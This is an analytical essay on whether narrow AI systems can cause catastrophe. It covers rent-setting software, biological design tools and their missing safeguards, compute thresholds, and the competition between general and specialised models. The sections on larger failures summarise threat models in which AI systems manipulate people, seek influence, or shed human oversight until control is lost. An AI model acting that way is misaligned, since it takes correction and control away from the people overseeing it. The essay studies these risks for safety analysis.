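New rules don't necessarily bring margins down either. According to DICE, petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre in the first two weeks after Germany introduced new fuel-price regulation on 1 April 2026, though the increase may not last.

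### Rent-setting software

Critics accused American landlords of coordinating through RealPage's software. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage had used private information from competing landlords to set rents, and that its software had features to limit price decreases. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would require RealPage to stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates rents, to train models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor.

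A federal judge approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage didn't have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. In a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, dates the filing to 15 October. Other cases continue, including one brought by a group of states (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

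If the allegations are right, landlords gave their data to a common supplier, and the case shows how a shared narrow system can coordinate companies that are supposed to compete, not how independent programs can discover collusion. The law could deal with that, although it took about four years from the first lawsuits to the class settlements. Programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement are harder to deal with because, as Clark and Ershov explain, adopting them independently wouldn't break competition law in most jurisdictions.

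### Theories of larger failures

The argument in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) requires the least capable AI. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential more likely, or weakens people's ability to respond, even if it may not cause that destruction itself. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. They argue that AI can act as a risk factor by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, or by making information less reliable.

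This argument applies to existing narrow systems, such as facial recognition and content recommenders, and it identifies a source of risk that the concentration view misses by adding up risk only across highly capable systems. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century is 1%, and narrow AI raises it by a tenth. Narrow AI would then add 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk, even if no system were dangerous on its own. But that tenth is invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer plausible causal paths rather than estimates. They also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so their argument can't show whether narrow AI raises or lowers the total risk.

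In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how people could gradually lose control by optimising proxies. Machine learning makes it easier to achieve what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what they care about, such as less crime. At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As the systems improve, their effects become harder to understand, and companies and governments rely on them more. Eventually the systems become better at manipulating people than people are at reasoning about what is happening, and reform becomes very difficult.

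The hospital software is a real example of how this process could begin with only a narrow model. The later stages need far more capable systems, because a cost predictor can't persuade researchers not to check its results. Christiano also describes a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a war or other crisis, when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. That version assumes something close to the strategic agents that worry supporters of the concentration view.

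Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, emphasizes competition between systems more than their goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) is about processes that would continue in much the same way if someone replaced any one participant. In one of its stories, companies adopt AI tools that recommend profitable decisions, and then let AI take over management altogether. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and any that slows down for human oversight loses business. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

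Critch's story requires AI that can manage and supply whole companies, though many specialised systems could share the work. The petrol study fits the theory poorly in one respect, because in its small markets a single station that hadn't adopted the software was apparently enough to prevent higher margins, so replacing one participant did matter.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. If AI replaces most of that work and participation, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if no AI seeks power. The effects could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

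Their argument assumes AI that can compete with humans at almost everything. Drexler's comprehensive services would meet that condition even without a unified agent, so a world of such services could still face this kind of catastrophe. Today's fraud scorers and demand forecasters don't come close to meeting it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI agents can fail as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It focuses mainly on advanced agents, but the booksellers and the simulated Q-learning sellers show that some of these failures need very little intelligence. More capable agents could cause the same problems in work with much higher stakes.

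### When a failure becomes irreversible

People recovered from the flash crash partly because stopping trade for five seconds did almost no harm. Exchanges also knew roughly what shares had been worth at 2:40, so they could identify and cancel the absurd trades. Renters could seek compensation because the courts didn't depend on RealPage. A failure of interacting narrow systems would become a permanent catastrophe only if people couldn't correct it in ways like these.

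In the simplest case, narrow systems control an action that nobody can undo. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If other software had been able to launch missiles in response, the two narrow systems could have caused a disaster without any general intelligence. The danger would have come from the permission to launch, so one system with that permission matters more than many systems that only rank ads.

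Dependence on automation could also make stopping a system as harmful as letting it run. Suppose a city's shops hold three days of food and use software to order more. A failure is a nuisance if staff can restore ordering within two days. But if the backup has the same fault and nobody remembers how to order by hand, restoring ordering might take three weeks, and people could go hungry. Humanity would probably recover even from that, unless similar failures hit many countries at once and also disrupted the power, transport and communications needed for repairs. Decades of reliable service from narrow models could increase this danger by encouraging companies to abandon manual alternatives, although a good service record doesn't show whether they have.

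A gradual loss of control would be harder to stop because there might be no obvious moment to intervene. People would also need an independent way to tell that the measures were wrong, as Obermeyer and colleagues had with patients' health records, and enough power to act on what they found. Narrow models can gradually weaken both, but making the loss permanent would probably require systems that can also do the work of the people who might otherwise reverse it.

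## Specialised models with dangerous capabilities

The concentration view is weaker for misuse than for loss of control, because a person can supply the plan and use a model for only one difficult technical task. The main examples of models that might do this are biological design models. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but an attacker might use them to make a disease or toxin more harmful.

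### Narrow scope and high capability

A model's generality and its capability vary separately, though people often use "narrow" to mean "weak", probably because most of the narrow models they meet can't do anything alarming. Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. A chess engine is also narrow and highly capable, but it can't help anyone start an epidemic, so the danger depends on the model's field as well as its level of skill.

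Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* applies the same reasoning to AI risk as a whole. It predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. That forecast looks weaker now that the strongest general models are expert in many fields. The underlying claim, that one dangerous ability can be enough to create such a risk, doesn't depend on the forecast.

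### What the models predict and generate

Biologists write proteins and DNA as strings of letters, one for each chemical unit, and a model can learn patterns in these strings much as a language model learns patterns in text. Some models make predictions, such as what a mutation will do or how well a virus will resist a drug. Others generate designs for proteins, small molecules or stretches of DNA. A drug company might use one to design a protein that attaches to a particular part of a cancer cell.

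The same ability can often be used to help or to harm. A model that predicts which mutations would let a virus evade immunity can help vaccine makers prepare for them, but it could also help someone who wants to create such a virus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers in one early demonstration took a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

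Researchers have also used a biological foundation model to design whole virus genomes, the first complete genomes designed with generative AI. When they made some of these viruses in a laboratory, the viruses infected and killed bacteria, though viruses of this kind don't infect people. AI-generated designs often fail, so someone still has to test them to find the ones that work.

Biological foundation models are narrow only in a loose sense. They can support many different tasks within biology, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts them as general-purpose. But they can't write an email or plan a robbery, so they are much narrower than frontier language models.

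### Why compute thresholds can miss them

Most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* by the research organisation Epoch AI. The largest in its database include Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, and another model with 100 billion. Few developers report their training compute. Reported totals range from 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the largest is about a hundredth of what a frontier language model takes.

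One reason is presumably that a protein model doesn't have to learn law, programming and French. Another is that good biological data is scarce, which Epoch AI thinks holds back progress more than a lack of computing power does. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) say that a model's abilities, including the worrying ones, depend closely on the type of data it was trained on. Two models of the same size could therefore pose very different risks if one had learned from human viruses and the other from plant enzymes. In several classes of biological model, larger versions also don't consistently perform better than smaller ones, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, a 2026 post on LessWrong.

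If a regulator reviewed every model that took at least a tenth as much computing to train as a frontier model, the largest biological model would fall short of the threshold by a factor of ten. The regulator could set a lower threshold for biology, as a 2023 US executive order did for models trained mainly on biological sequences (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) mentions the provision). But the reported training totals differ by a factor of ten million, so a threshold low enough to catch every dangerous model would probably also catch much harmless university research.

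Adapting an existing model is another way to stay under a compute threshold, since the extra training usually takes much less computation than the original training did. Epoch AI found that about one in five biological models were adapted from another developer's model.

### How many there are, and how many have safeguards

The most careful attempt to pick out the dangerous models is the Global Risk Index, which the research institute RAND Europe produced with CLTR in 2025. Zakaria (2026) explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team found 1,131 tools, mostly by searching the scientific literature, and shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced. It then chose 57 for close assessment, spread over eight categories such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. Each tool's score combined how useful its abilities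 would be for misuse with how mature and available it was.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", the category of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the Red share as 23% and adds that 61.5% of the Red tools were fully open source, which is eight tools.

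The 23% applies only to the 57 tools assessed, not to biological AI in general, because the team chose them from tools that already looked advanced and deliberately included a range of abilities relevant to misuse. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, but that isn't a good estimate of the overall rate either, because nobody assessed the other 1,074 as closely. Thirteen is therefore a minimum, by the index's own standard. RAND is now building an observatory to update the assessments continuously, since new tools appear quickly. Most of the 57 were less than 18 months old when the team did its research.

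Epoch AI's count covers more models but examines each in less depth. It includes 1,196 models released since September 2024, among them frontier language models. Epoch AI found roughly 34,000 candidate papers in academic databases and used language models to screen them and extract the details. Researchers reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every case that the language models had marked as having a safeguard.

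Only 3.2% of the models had any documented safeguard, such as restricted access, filtered outputs or training data that left out dangerous sequences. The share was 95% among frontier language models and 1.4%, or about 17 models, among the rest. An earlier study of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards on 3%.

Most biological models may not need safeguards, so these percentages may be less alarming than they look. A model that predicts how the body absorbs a drug counts as unprotected, just like one that predicts how a virus could spread faster. The share of Red tools that have effective safeguards would be more useful, but neither count provides it. Epoch AI didn't test whether the safeguards work, and it warns that some are easy to remove once a developer has released the model's parameters. Its checking by hand would have removed false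 reports of safeguards but not found safeguards that the software had missed, so the true share of models with safeguards could be somewhat higher. The database also leaves out most of what drug companies build for themselves.

The models' capabilities are even harder to assess. The LessWrong post points out that a catalogue can list a model's size and safeguards without showing what the model enables. The evidence on trends is also mixed. Zakaria reports rapid growth in the number of tools in every category, whereas Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that scaling was rapid between 2017 and 2021 but then slowed notably. Both could be right, because researchers can publish many more models without making them much larger.

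### Wei Dai's argument about order

If dangerous abilities can be narrow, a world of separate AI services might be less safe than Drexler hoped. Wei Dai argued this in 2019, in a comment on Richard Ngo's essay about comprehensive AI services. Dai thought that many services that increase risk only have to solve technical problems, while many that reduce risk need broad reasoning, especially those that would help people avoid serious mistakes. The risky services would therefore probably arrive first, possibly years before the protective ones.

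Dai concluded that the services approach was "actually quite unsafe" and hard to make safe, whereas a general agent would be highly unsafe by default but safety research might fix it. Dai therefore opposed pushing for a world of services, at least until people understood the situation better. Dai also warned that predictions about the order in which services would arrive should have very wide error bars.

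Ngo originally ended *Comments on CAIS* by recommending research into making such a world more likely. After reading the comment, Ngo called it a good point, admitted that the recommendation was poorly thought through and withdrew it. Ngo's revised ending is more cautious and calls it worthwhile to investigate how systems of bounded parts might be safer "or more dangerous" than the alternatives.

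Rohin Shah was more hopeful, and suggested in a separate discussion that people could build services to assess how disruptive a new technology would be, or to find blind spots in their own thinking. Dai doubted that narrow methods could do this, because there are few past examples to learn from and new technologies differ from old ones. Dai thought a general reasoner might manage it, but that by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many new technologies for people to cope with. Dai also expected it to be hard to limit access to the simpler services that came first. The eight open-source Red tools are an example of that problem.

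The rest of the argument fits biology less well. Designing vaccines and detecting new pathogens are also narrow technical tasks, so some protective tools can arrive as early as the dangerous ones. General language models have also improved at the same time as biological design models, so broad reasoning has come sooner than it would under the argument's assumptions.

I think the dangerous tools may still have a head start, because anyone can use a design model on the day its developer releases it, while a vaccine design protects nobody until a company has tested, made and distributed the vaccine. As an invented example, if dangerous tools add a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year until the defences are ready, a five-year delay adds about 1% in total, compared with 0.2% for a one-year delay. It therefore matters which arrives first, even if the defences eventually work perfectly.

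### Expertise, materials and laboratory work

The main counterargument is that a design is only a computer file, and turning it into a weapon would take equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures. Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think these are still serious obstacles for novices. Even running the software can be difficult, because many of the advanced tools require knowledge of both biology and programming. Transformer compares narrow AI to a gun in the hands of a toddler, but firing a gun takes less skill than using many of these tools.

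A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let *d* be the chance that an attacker obtains a design that works, and *r* the chance that everything else succeeds. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is:

$$P = d \times r$$

If *d* is 20% and *r* is 1%, the attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time. A perfect design model would raise *d* to 100%, but the chance of success only to 1%. If design was already easy, a better model adds very little to the chance of success, although it might make a successful attack more harmful.

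General AI, however, can raise *r*. If an assistant tripled it, the chance of success with a perfect design would rise from 1% to 3%. Each technology makes the other more dangerous, which is the main concern of the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The forum's members build frontier models, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what those models contribute. It notes that an assistant can increase the risk without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use existing tools. It cites a RAND test from June 2026 in which agents could already carry out the initial steps of choosing and operating biological tools.

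There is less evidence about how much this helps a person in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, outperformed 94% of experts in a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, but giving good advice is easier than carrying it out. Early studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no benefit, though they were small and the models are now out of date. A later study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that general models can already guide a motivated user. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic, and experts found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. That is a reason to prepare,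 but the exercise doesn't measure how likely such an attack is.

How much of the danger comes from the general assistant depends largely on the attacker's expertise. A novice would need the assistant at nearly every step, so most of the danger would still come from a general system, much as the concentration view holds. Safeguards on that system could then help a lot. A trained virologist might need only the design model, which probably has no safeguards. Researchers still disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or experts.

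Controls on physical materials would work against both. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures, including making weapon materials harder to get and protecting biological tools and datasets. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen customers' requests, whichever model produced the design.

### What this means for ordinary narrow models

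The concentration view needs to change to account for this exception. A list of potentially catastrophic systems should include any model whose abilities, combined with what a person or another AI could supply, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. That adds at least some of the Red tools, and perhaps many tools that nobody has assessed.

Someone planning an attack gains nothing from a fraud model's estimate that a card payment is 91% likely to be fraudulent, or from demand forecasts and ad rankings, however good the attacker's other tools are. The long service records of these models are also irrelevant to biological tools, most of which are recent and come from universities. A survey of the models that banks and retailers have kept in production wouldn't include any of them.

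## Whether general models will displace specialised ones

General models could displace both protein design models and fraud scorers if they learn to do the same tasks better. People who expect this often cite the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Its historical evidence is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the forecast requires.

### The lesson from chess, Go, speech and vision

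Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have eventually beaten methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In computer chess, most researchers tried to program human understanding of the game into their machines. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on a massive search through possible moves and replies. The researchers who had favoured human understanding complained that brute force wasn't a general strategy and wasn't how people played chess.

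Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search on a large scale. The successful programs also played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is.

In the 1970s DARPA, a US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others did better with hidden Markov models, which estimate from data how likely one sound is to follow another. Deep learning later improved on these models with even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, neural networks that learn features from data replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

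Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as if the supply were fixed. If the cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about 2.8 times as much computation at the end of a three-year project, but about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. Building human knowledge into a method can therefore give the best results within one project but worse results in the long run than relying on more computation. It also tends to complicate the method in ways that make it harder to scale up.

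### General methods and general models

The lesson is about general methods, which work on many problems, whereas the forecast is about general models, which are single trained systems that can do many tasks. The machine that beat Kasparov had special hardware and could only play chess. AlphaZero is an even clearer example. Google DeepMind used one general learning method to produce three narrow models, training a separate network for each of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

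A specialised ad ranker can be just as consistent with the bitter lesson. Its developers may have trained it on billions of records of who clicked on what, without giving it a theory of why people click, and it may keep improving with more data and computation. The bitter lesson implies that this ranker will beat one built from handwritten rules about shoppers, but it doesn't imply that a model that can also translate French will rank adverts better.

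In slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. Even the hard reading allows a separate model for every task, as long as each is very large. Rohin Shah's argument from end-to-end training does not rule out specialised models either, because developers can train a narrow system end to end.

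The lesson does count against narrow models that depend on hand-picked features, such as the regressions that courts use, but their successors could be narrow too.

### When a general model is worth its cost

For general models to displace specialised ones, what a model gains on a task from training on other tasks has to be worth more than the extra cost of using it there. Let *F* be the cost of setting up a model and *c* the cost of each decision, with the subscripts *G* and *S* for the general and specialised models. Let *b* be the value per decision of any improvement in accuracy from the general model. Over *N* decisions, the general model is the better choice if:

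$$F_G + N(c_G-b) < F_S + Nc_S$$

Suppose a specialised fraud scorer costs $100,000 to build and 0.01 cents per payment to run, while a general model costs $1,000 to set up and 1 cent per payment. If they are equally accurate, the general model is cheaper up to 10 million payments and the specialised one is cheaper after that. A small online shop may never process that many payments, whereas a large bank could do so within days. But if the general model catches enough extra fraud to save 1 cent per payment, it costs less overall at any volume.

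If both running costs fell tenfold, the break-even point would rise from 10 million payments to 100 million. General models could then take over many more jobs, but specialised models would still be cheaper for the busiest ones.

The value of *b* depends largely on how much the tasks have in common and how much data the company already has. A model with a hundred labelled examples of a new kind of fraud can gain a lot from what it learned on other tasks, but one with a billion records of ordinary payments has less to gain. In that case a general model might even do worse than a specialised one, making *b* negative. General models are also attractive where requests vary widely or the job keeps changing. Specialised models have the advantage where the inputs have a fixed format, the answer is due within milliseconds, or the owner has to test every version carefully.

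### Language processing

Language met nearly all the conditions that favour general models. Knowledge of words and the world helps with translating, summarising and answering questions. Ordinary text was plentiful, while examples that people had labelled for a particular task were expensive.

Before deep learning, a program that extracted facts from documents typically passed the text through a chain of components. One might label the nouns and verbs, another work out the grammar and a third pick out the names of people and companies. That changed with BERT, which Google trained on a large body of text and released in 2018. Developers then trained a separate copy for each task. Within a few years, larger models could do many of the tasks from instructions alone. Even Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that language models have made it relatively trivial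 to build a translation app.

General models often made the old components' jobs unnecessary without having to do them better. Someone who wants a summary, for example, doesn't need a list of nouns. A narrow model with a good record at an intermediate step can therefore fall out of use without ever losing a direct comparison.

General models now dominate new work on language, but some specialised models remain in use where speed and volume matter. One is Tab, a model in the coding tool Cursor that completes code as a programmer types. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the AI researcher Khurram Javed says Cursor collects data from many Tab users and then updates the model in batches. This is the kind of task-specific data that makes a specialised model worth keeping.

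### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within about a year. Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

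At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Both were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems, so it had some specialised help.

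By 2026, general models were solving research problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model, rather than a system trained specifically for mathematics, built to search through proof strategies or aimed at this problem.

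Hundreds more results followed in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal frontier model, which is a less explicit description than the one in May, though "frontier model" usually means a general one. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples. The model's results came with complete Lean proofs in 42% of cases, though such proofs had been AlphaProof's speciality.

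Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about 11 times that in total. Even $11,000 is cheap for solving an important open problem, but nobody would spend $100 to check a £30 card payment. The same model can therefore replace a specialised theorem prover but be too expensive to replace a fraud scorer.

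In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude, the company's general-purpose model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the formal statement and the proof were correct (Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof and ran a second, independently written checker, with no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

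The October results are better evidence of what a general model can do with little help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of them came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Both sets of results came from systems that can also write emails and software, so mathematics at this level evidently does not require AlphaProof's specialised training.

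Specialised software is still essential for checking the proofs. Lean's checkers only test whether each step is valid, and once a proof had passed, mathematicians could accept it even though nobody had read it in full. General models took over finding proofs, which gave these narrow programs much more to check.

### Chess and protein structure

Specialised systems still lead in chess. Stockfish, a chess engine, examines millions of positions a second and evaluates them with a small neural network. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general language models that Google's Kaggle platform held in August 2025. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, guessed that o3 played like an amateur rated about 1,200. Stockfish is rated above 3,500 on engine rating lists, although engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable.

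The standard rating formula predicts the weaker player's average score per game from the rating gap *D*, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

Even with a gap of 2,000 rating points, the weaker player would be expected to score about one point in 100,000 games. General models have improved a great deal since that tournament, but the gap was very large. There is also little reason to close it, because a general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish.

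The leading systems for predicting protein structure are also specialised. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, trained on structures measured in laboratories, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Training on legal or French texts probably wouldn't help much with that. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules, so it has become more general, but only within molecular biology. The agents that RAND tested in June 2026 operated biological tools instead of doing the tools' work themselves.

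Exact rules alone are a poor guide to which specialised systems will last. Mathematics has exact rules, as chess does, but seems closer to language in this respect. One difference from chess is that chess engines had already far surpassed humans before general models arrived, while specialised provers had not. Another is that mathematicians can describe almost any problem in words, and ideas from one area of mathematics often help in another.

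### The software around the model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the bitter lesson as an observation about methods, but they say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that it has "never been even close to true" for the development of AI products. Their example is social-media recommender systems, which choose what users see. Increasingly general machine-learning models power these systems, but companies still write the business logic, the user interface and other components by hand. These components can total about a million lines of code.

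Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the effort needed to make a computer do something new. Machine learning, for instance, let programmers collect examples instead of working out the logic of each task. They see a trend towards general systems that need no further development in translation and games, but not in jobs like driving, where learning from mistakes is dangerous. They add that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and that privacy concerns may stop it from sharing data with AI companies. Some learning may therefore have to happen separately in each organisation.

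The point about unwritten knowledge is a good reason to expect some specialised models to last. The recommender example is less relevant, because most of the million lines are ordinary software rather than a narrow model. A company could replace the model inside its recommender with a general one and keep nearly all the other code. Writing a million lines of code is also less of an obstacle than it was when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, because agents can now write large programs, as in the 11-day rewrite of Bun. Someone still has to decide what the program should do.

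### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton doubts that large language models are the general systems that will win. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether they were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to do much better and eventually replace language models, which would be another instance of the lesson.

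How well language models fit the lesson depends partly on what counts as human knowledge, and Rogers asks whose knowledge it is. A language model learns from what millions of people have written, which is quite different from a few researchers programming in their theory of chess. But the knowledge available to it is still limited to what people have recorded.

Patel suggested that language models could be a starting point for learning from experience, and mentioned their olympiad gold medal. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case because it involves working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas a system has to learn how the physical world behaves. He agreed that nothing in principle prevents researchers from starting with human knowledge and then using scalable methods, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because people became locked into relying on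 human knowledge.

Reasoning models already combine the two, since developers train them first on human text and then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The mathematical results of 2026 are therefore good evidence for Patel's suggestion, at least in mathematics, but they do little to resolve Sutton's doubt about the physical world.

By May 2026 Sutton sounded less certain. In a lecture at MIT, he treated language models as both an example of the lesson and a counterexample, and said "We just have to see" whether another approach would replace them (The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton founded Oak Lab to build AI that learns in real time. He now has a commercial interest in the limits of language models,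 though he described those limits before he started the company.

Javed, his co-founder, and Sutton object that a language model's weights normally don't change after release. In the Sequoia Capital interview, they defend a "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. Because an agent can only approximate the world, they argue, it should keep adjusting to the part it is in.

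This is a good argument for specialisation. Two copies of the same agent, one working in a bank and the other in a hospital, would gradually become different specialists. Javed says he wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without competing with 100,000 other users over what it learns. But unlike a fraud scorer, such a specialist could later learn a completely different job. It would also keep changing after its developer tested it, so it would lose the safety benefit Drexler saw in releasing a fixed version.

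Sutton and Javed don't yet have such a system. When a conventional network learns from one new example at a time, it can overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They propose giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change, and regularly adding new units with random weights. Sutton hopes to make this work within a couple of years. If he is right, language models may be a dead end for superintelligence, but their replacement would be a general agent that pursues goals and keeps learning. Catastrophic risk might then come later than people expect from current models, or from different companies, but it would still come mainly from general systems.

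### Danger without full displacement

A general system can become dangerous without replacing most narrow models. The worrying tasks are ones that narrow production models have never done, such as planning a long project, breaking into a well-defended computer network or running AI research. People do this work, so a general system that took it over would displace people and leave fraud-scoring models in place.

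The survival of narrow models in cheap, high-volume work also doesn't show that general systems have stalled. In the bank example, the choice depends on how much each payment check costs and how much extra fraud the general model catches. A model could go from disproving an Erdős conjecture to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis without much change in either. Banks had the same reasons to keep their fraud scorers in November 2026 as in May, although general models had become much better at mathematics in between.

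That improvement surprised even close observers. Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, might come in 2050.

People disagree about how much the proof matters for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, said people had named this result in advance as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Williams considers this possible but suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Testing models on long, messy real-world tasks would show how far the ability extends. A bank's choice of fraud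 scorer doesn't indicate how well general models would do on such tasks.

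## Whether profits from narrow models weaken the push toward general agents

One hopeful argument is that the bank's reasons for keeping its fraud scorer apply to the whole economy. If narrow models already provide most of AI's commercial value, companies have little to gain from general agents, which cost far more and may be dangerous, so the race to build them should slow.

Whether profits from narrow models weaken the push toward general agents depends on how much companies would gain by building agents as well. The 2026 accounts of Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic suggest that these companies expect to gain a great deal.

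### How tempting general agents would be

Drexler claimed that general agents offer no compelling value over services, reasoning that developers could use the same advances to build either. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be worth more than services, and he listed inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights among the bad reasons for building one. His argument doesn't depend on the profits of existing models. If he is right, a general agent would be a poor investment even for a company that had never used a narrow model, but a company with a profitable fraud scorer might still want one if he is wrong.

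Peter McCluskey, who found much of Drexler's picture convincing, tried to work out how strong the temptation would be by imagining that he ran a pizza company. With a few hundred employees, he could still dictate every recipe and policy, though this would take most of his attention. With thousands, he would have to let others decide whom to hire and how to balance taste against health. To build a business empire, he would stop managing and invest in many companies, rewarding those that promised the most future profit. Keeping tight control would limit his growth at every stage. McCluskey took this as weak evidence that people will give AI systems broader goals too, though perhaps only after the systems have become superhuman.

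High-speed trading is a harder case for Drexler because people are too slow to approve each trade. A firm might be tempted to tell an AI to maximise its returns over many years. McCluskey expected that a safer design would usually earn about as much. People and AI tools would choose the strategy beforehand. The trading program would then act without supervision, but it would only react to patterns in numbers and have no long-term goal.

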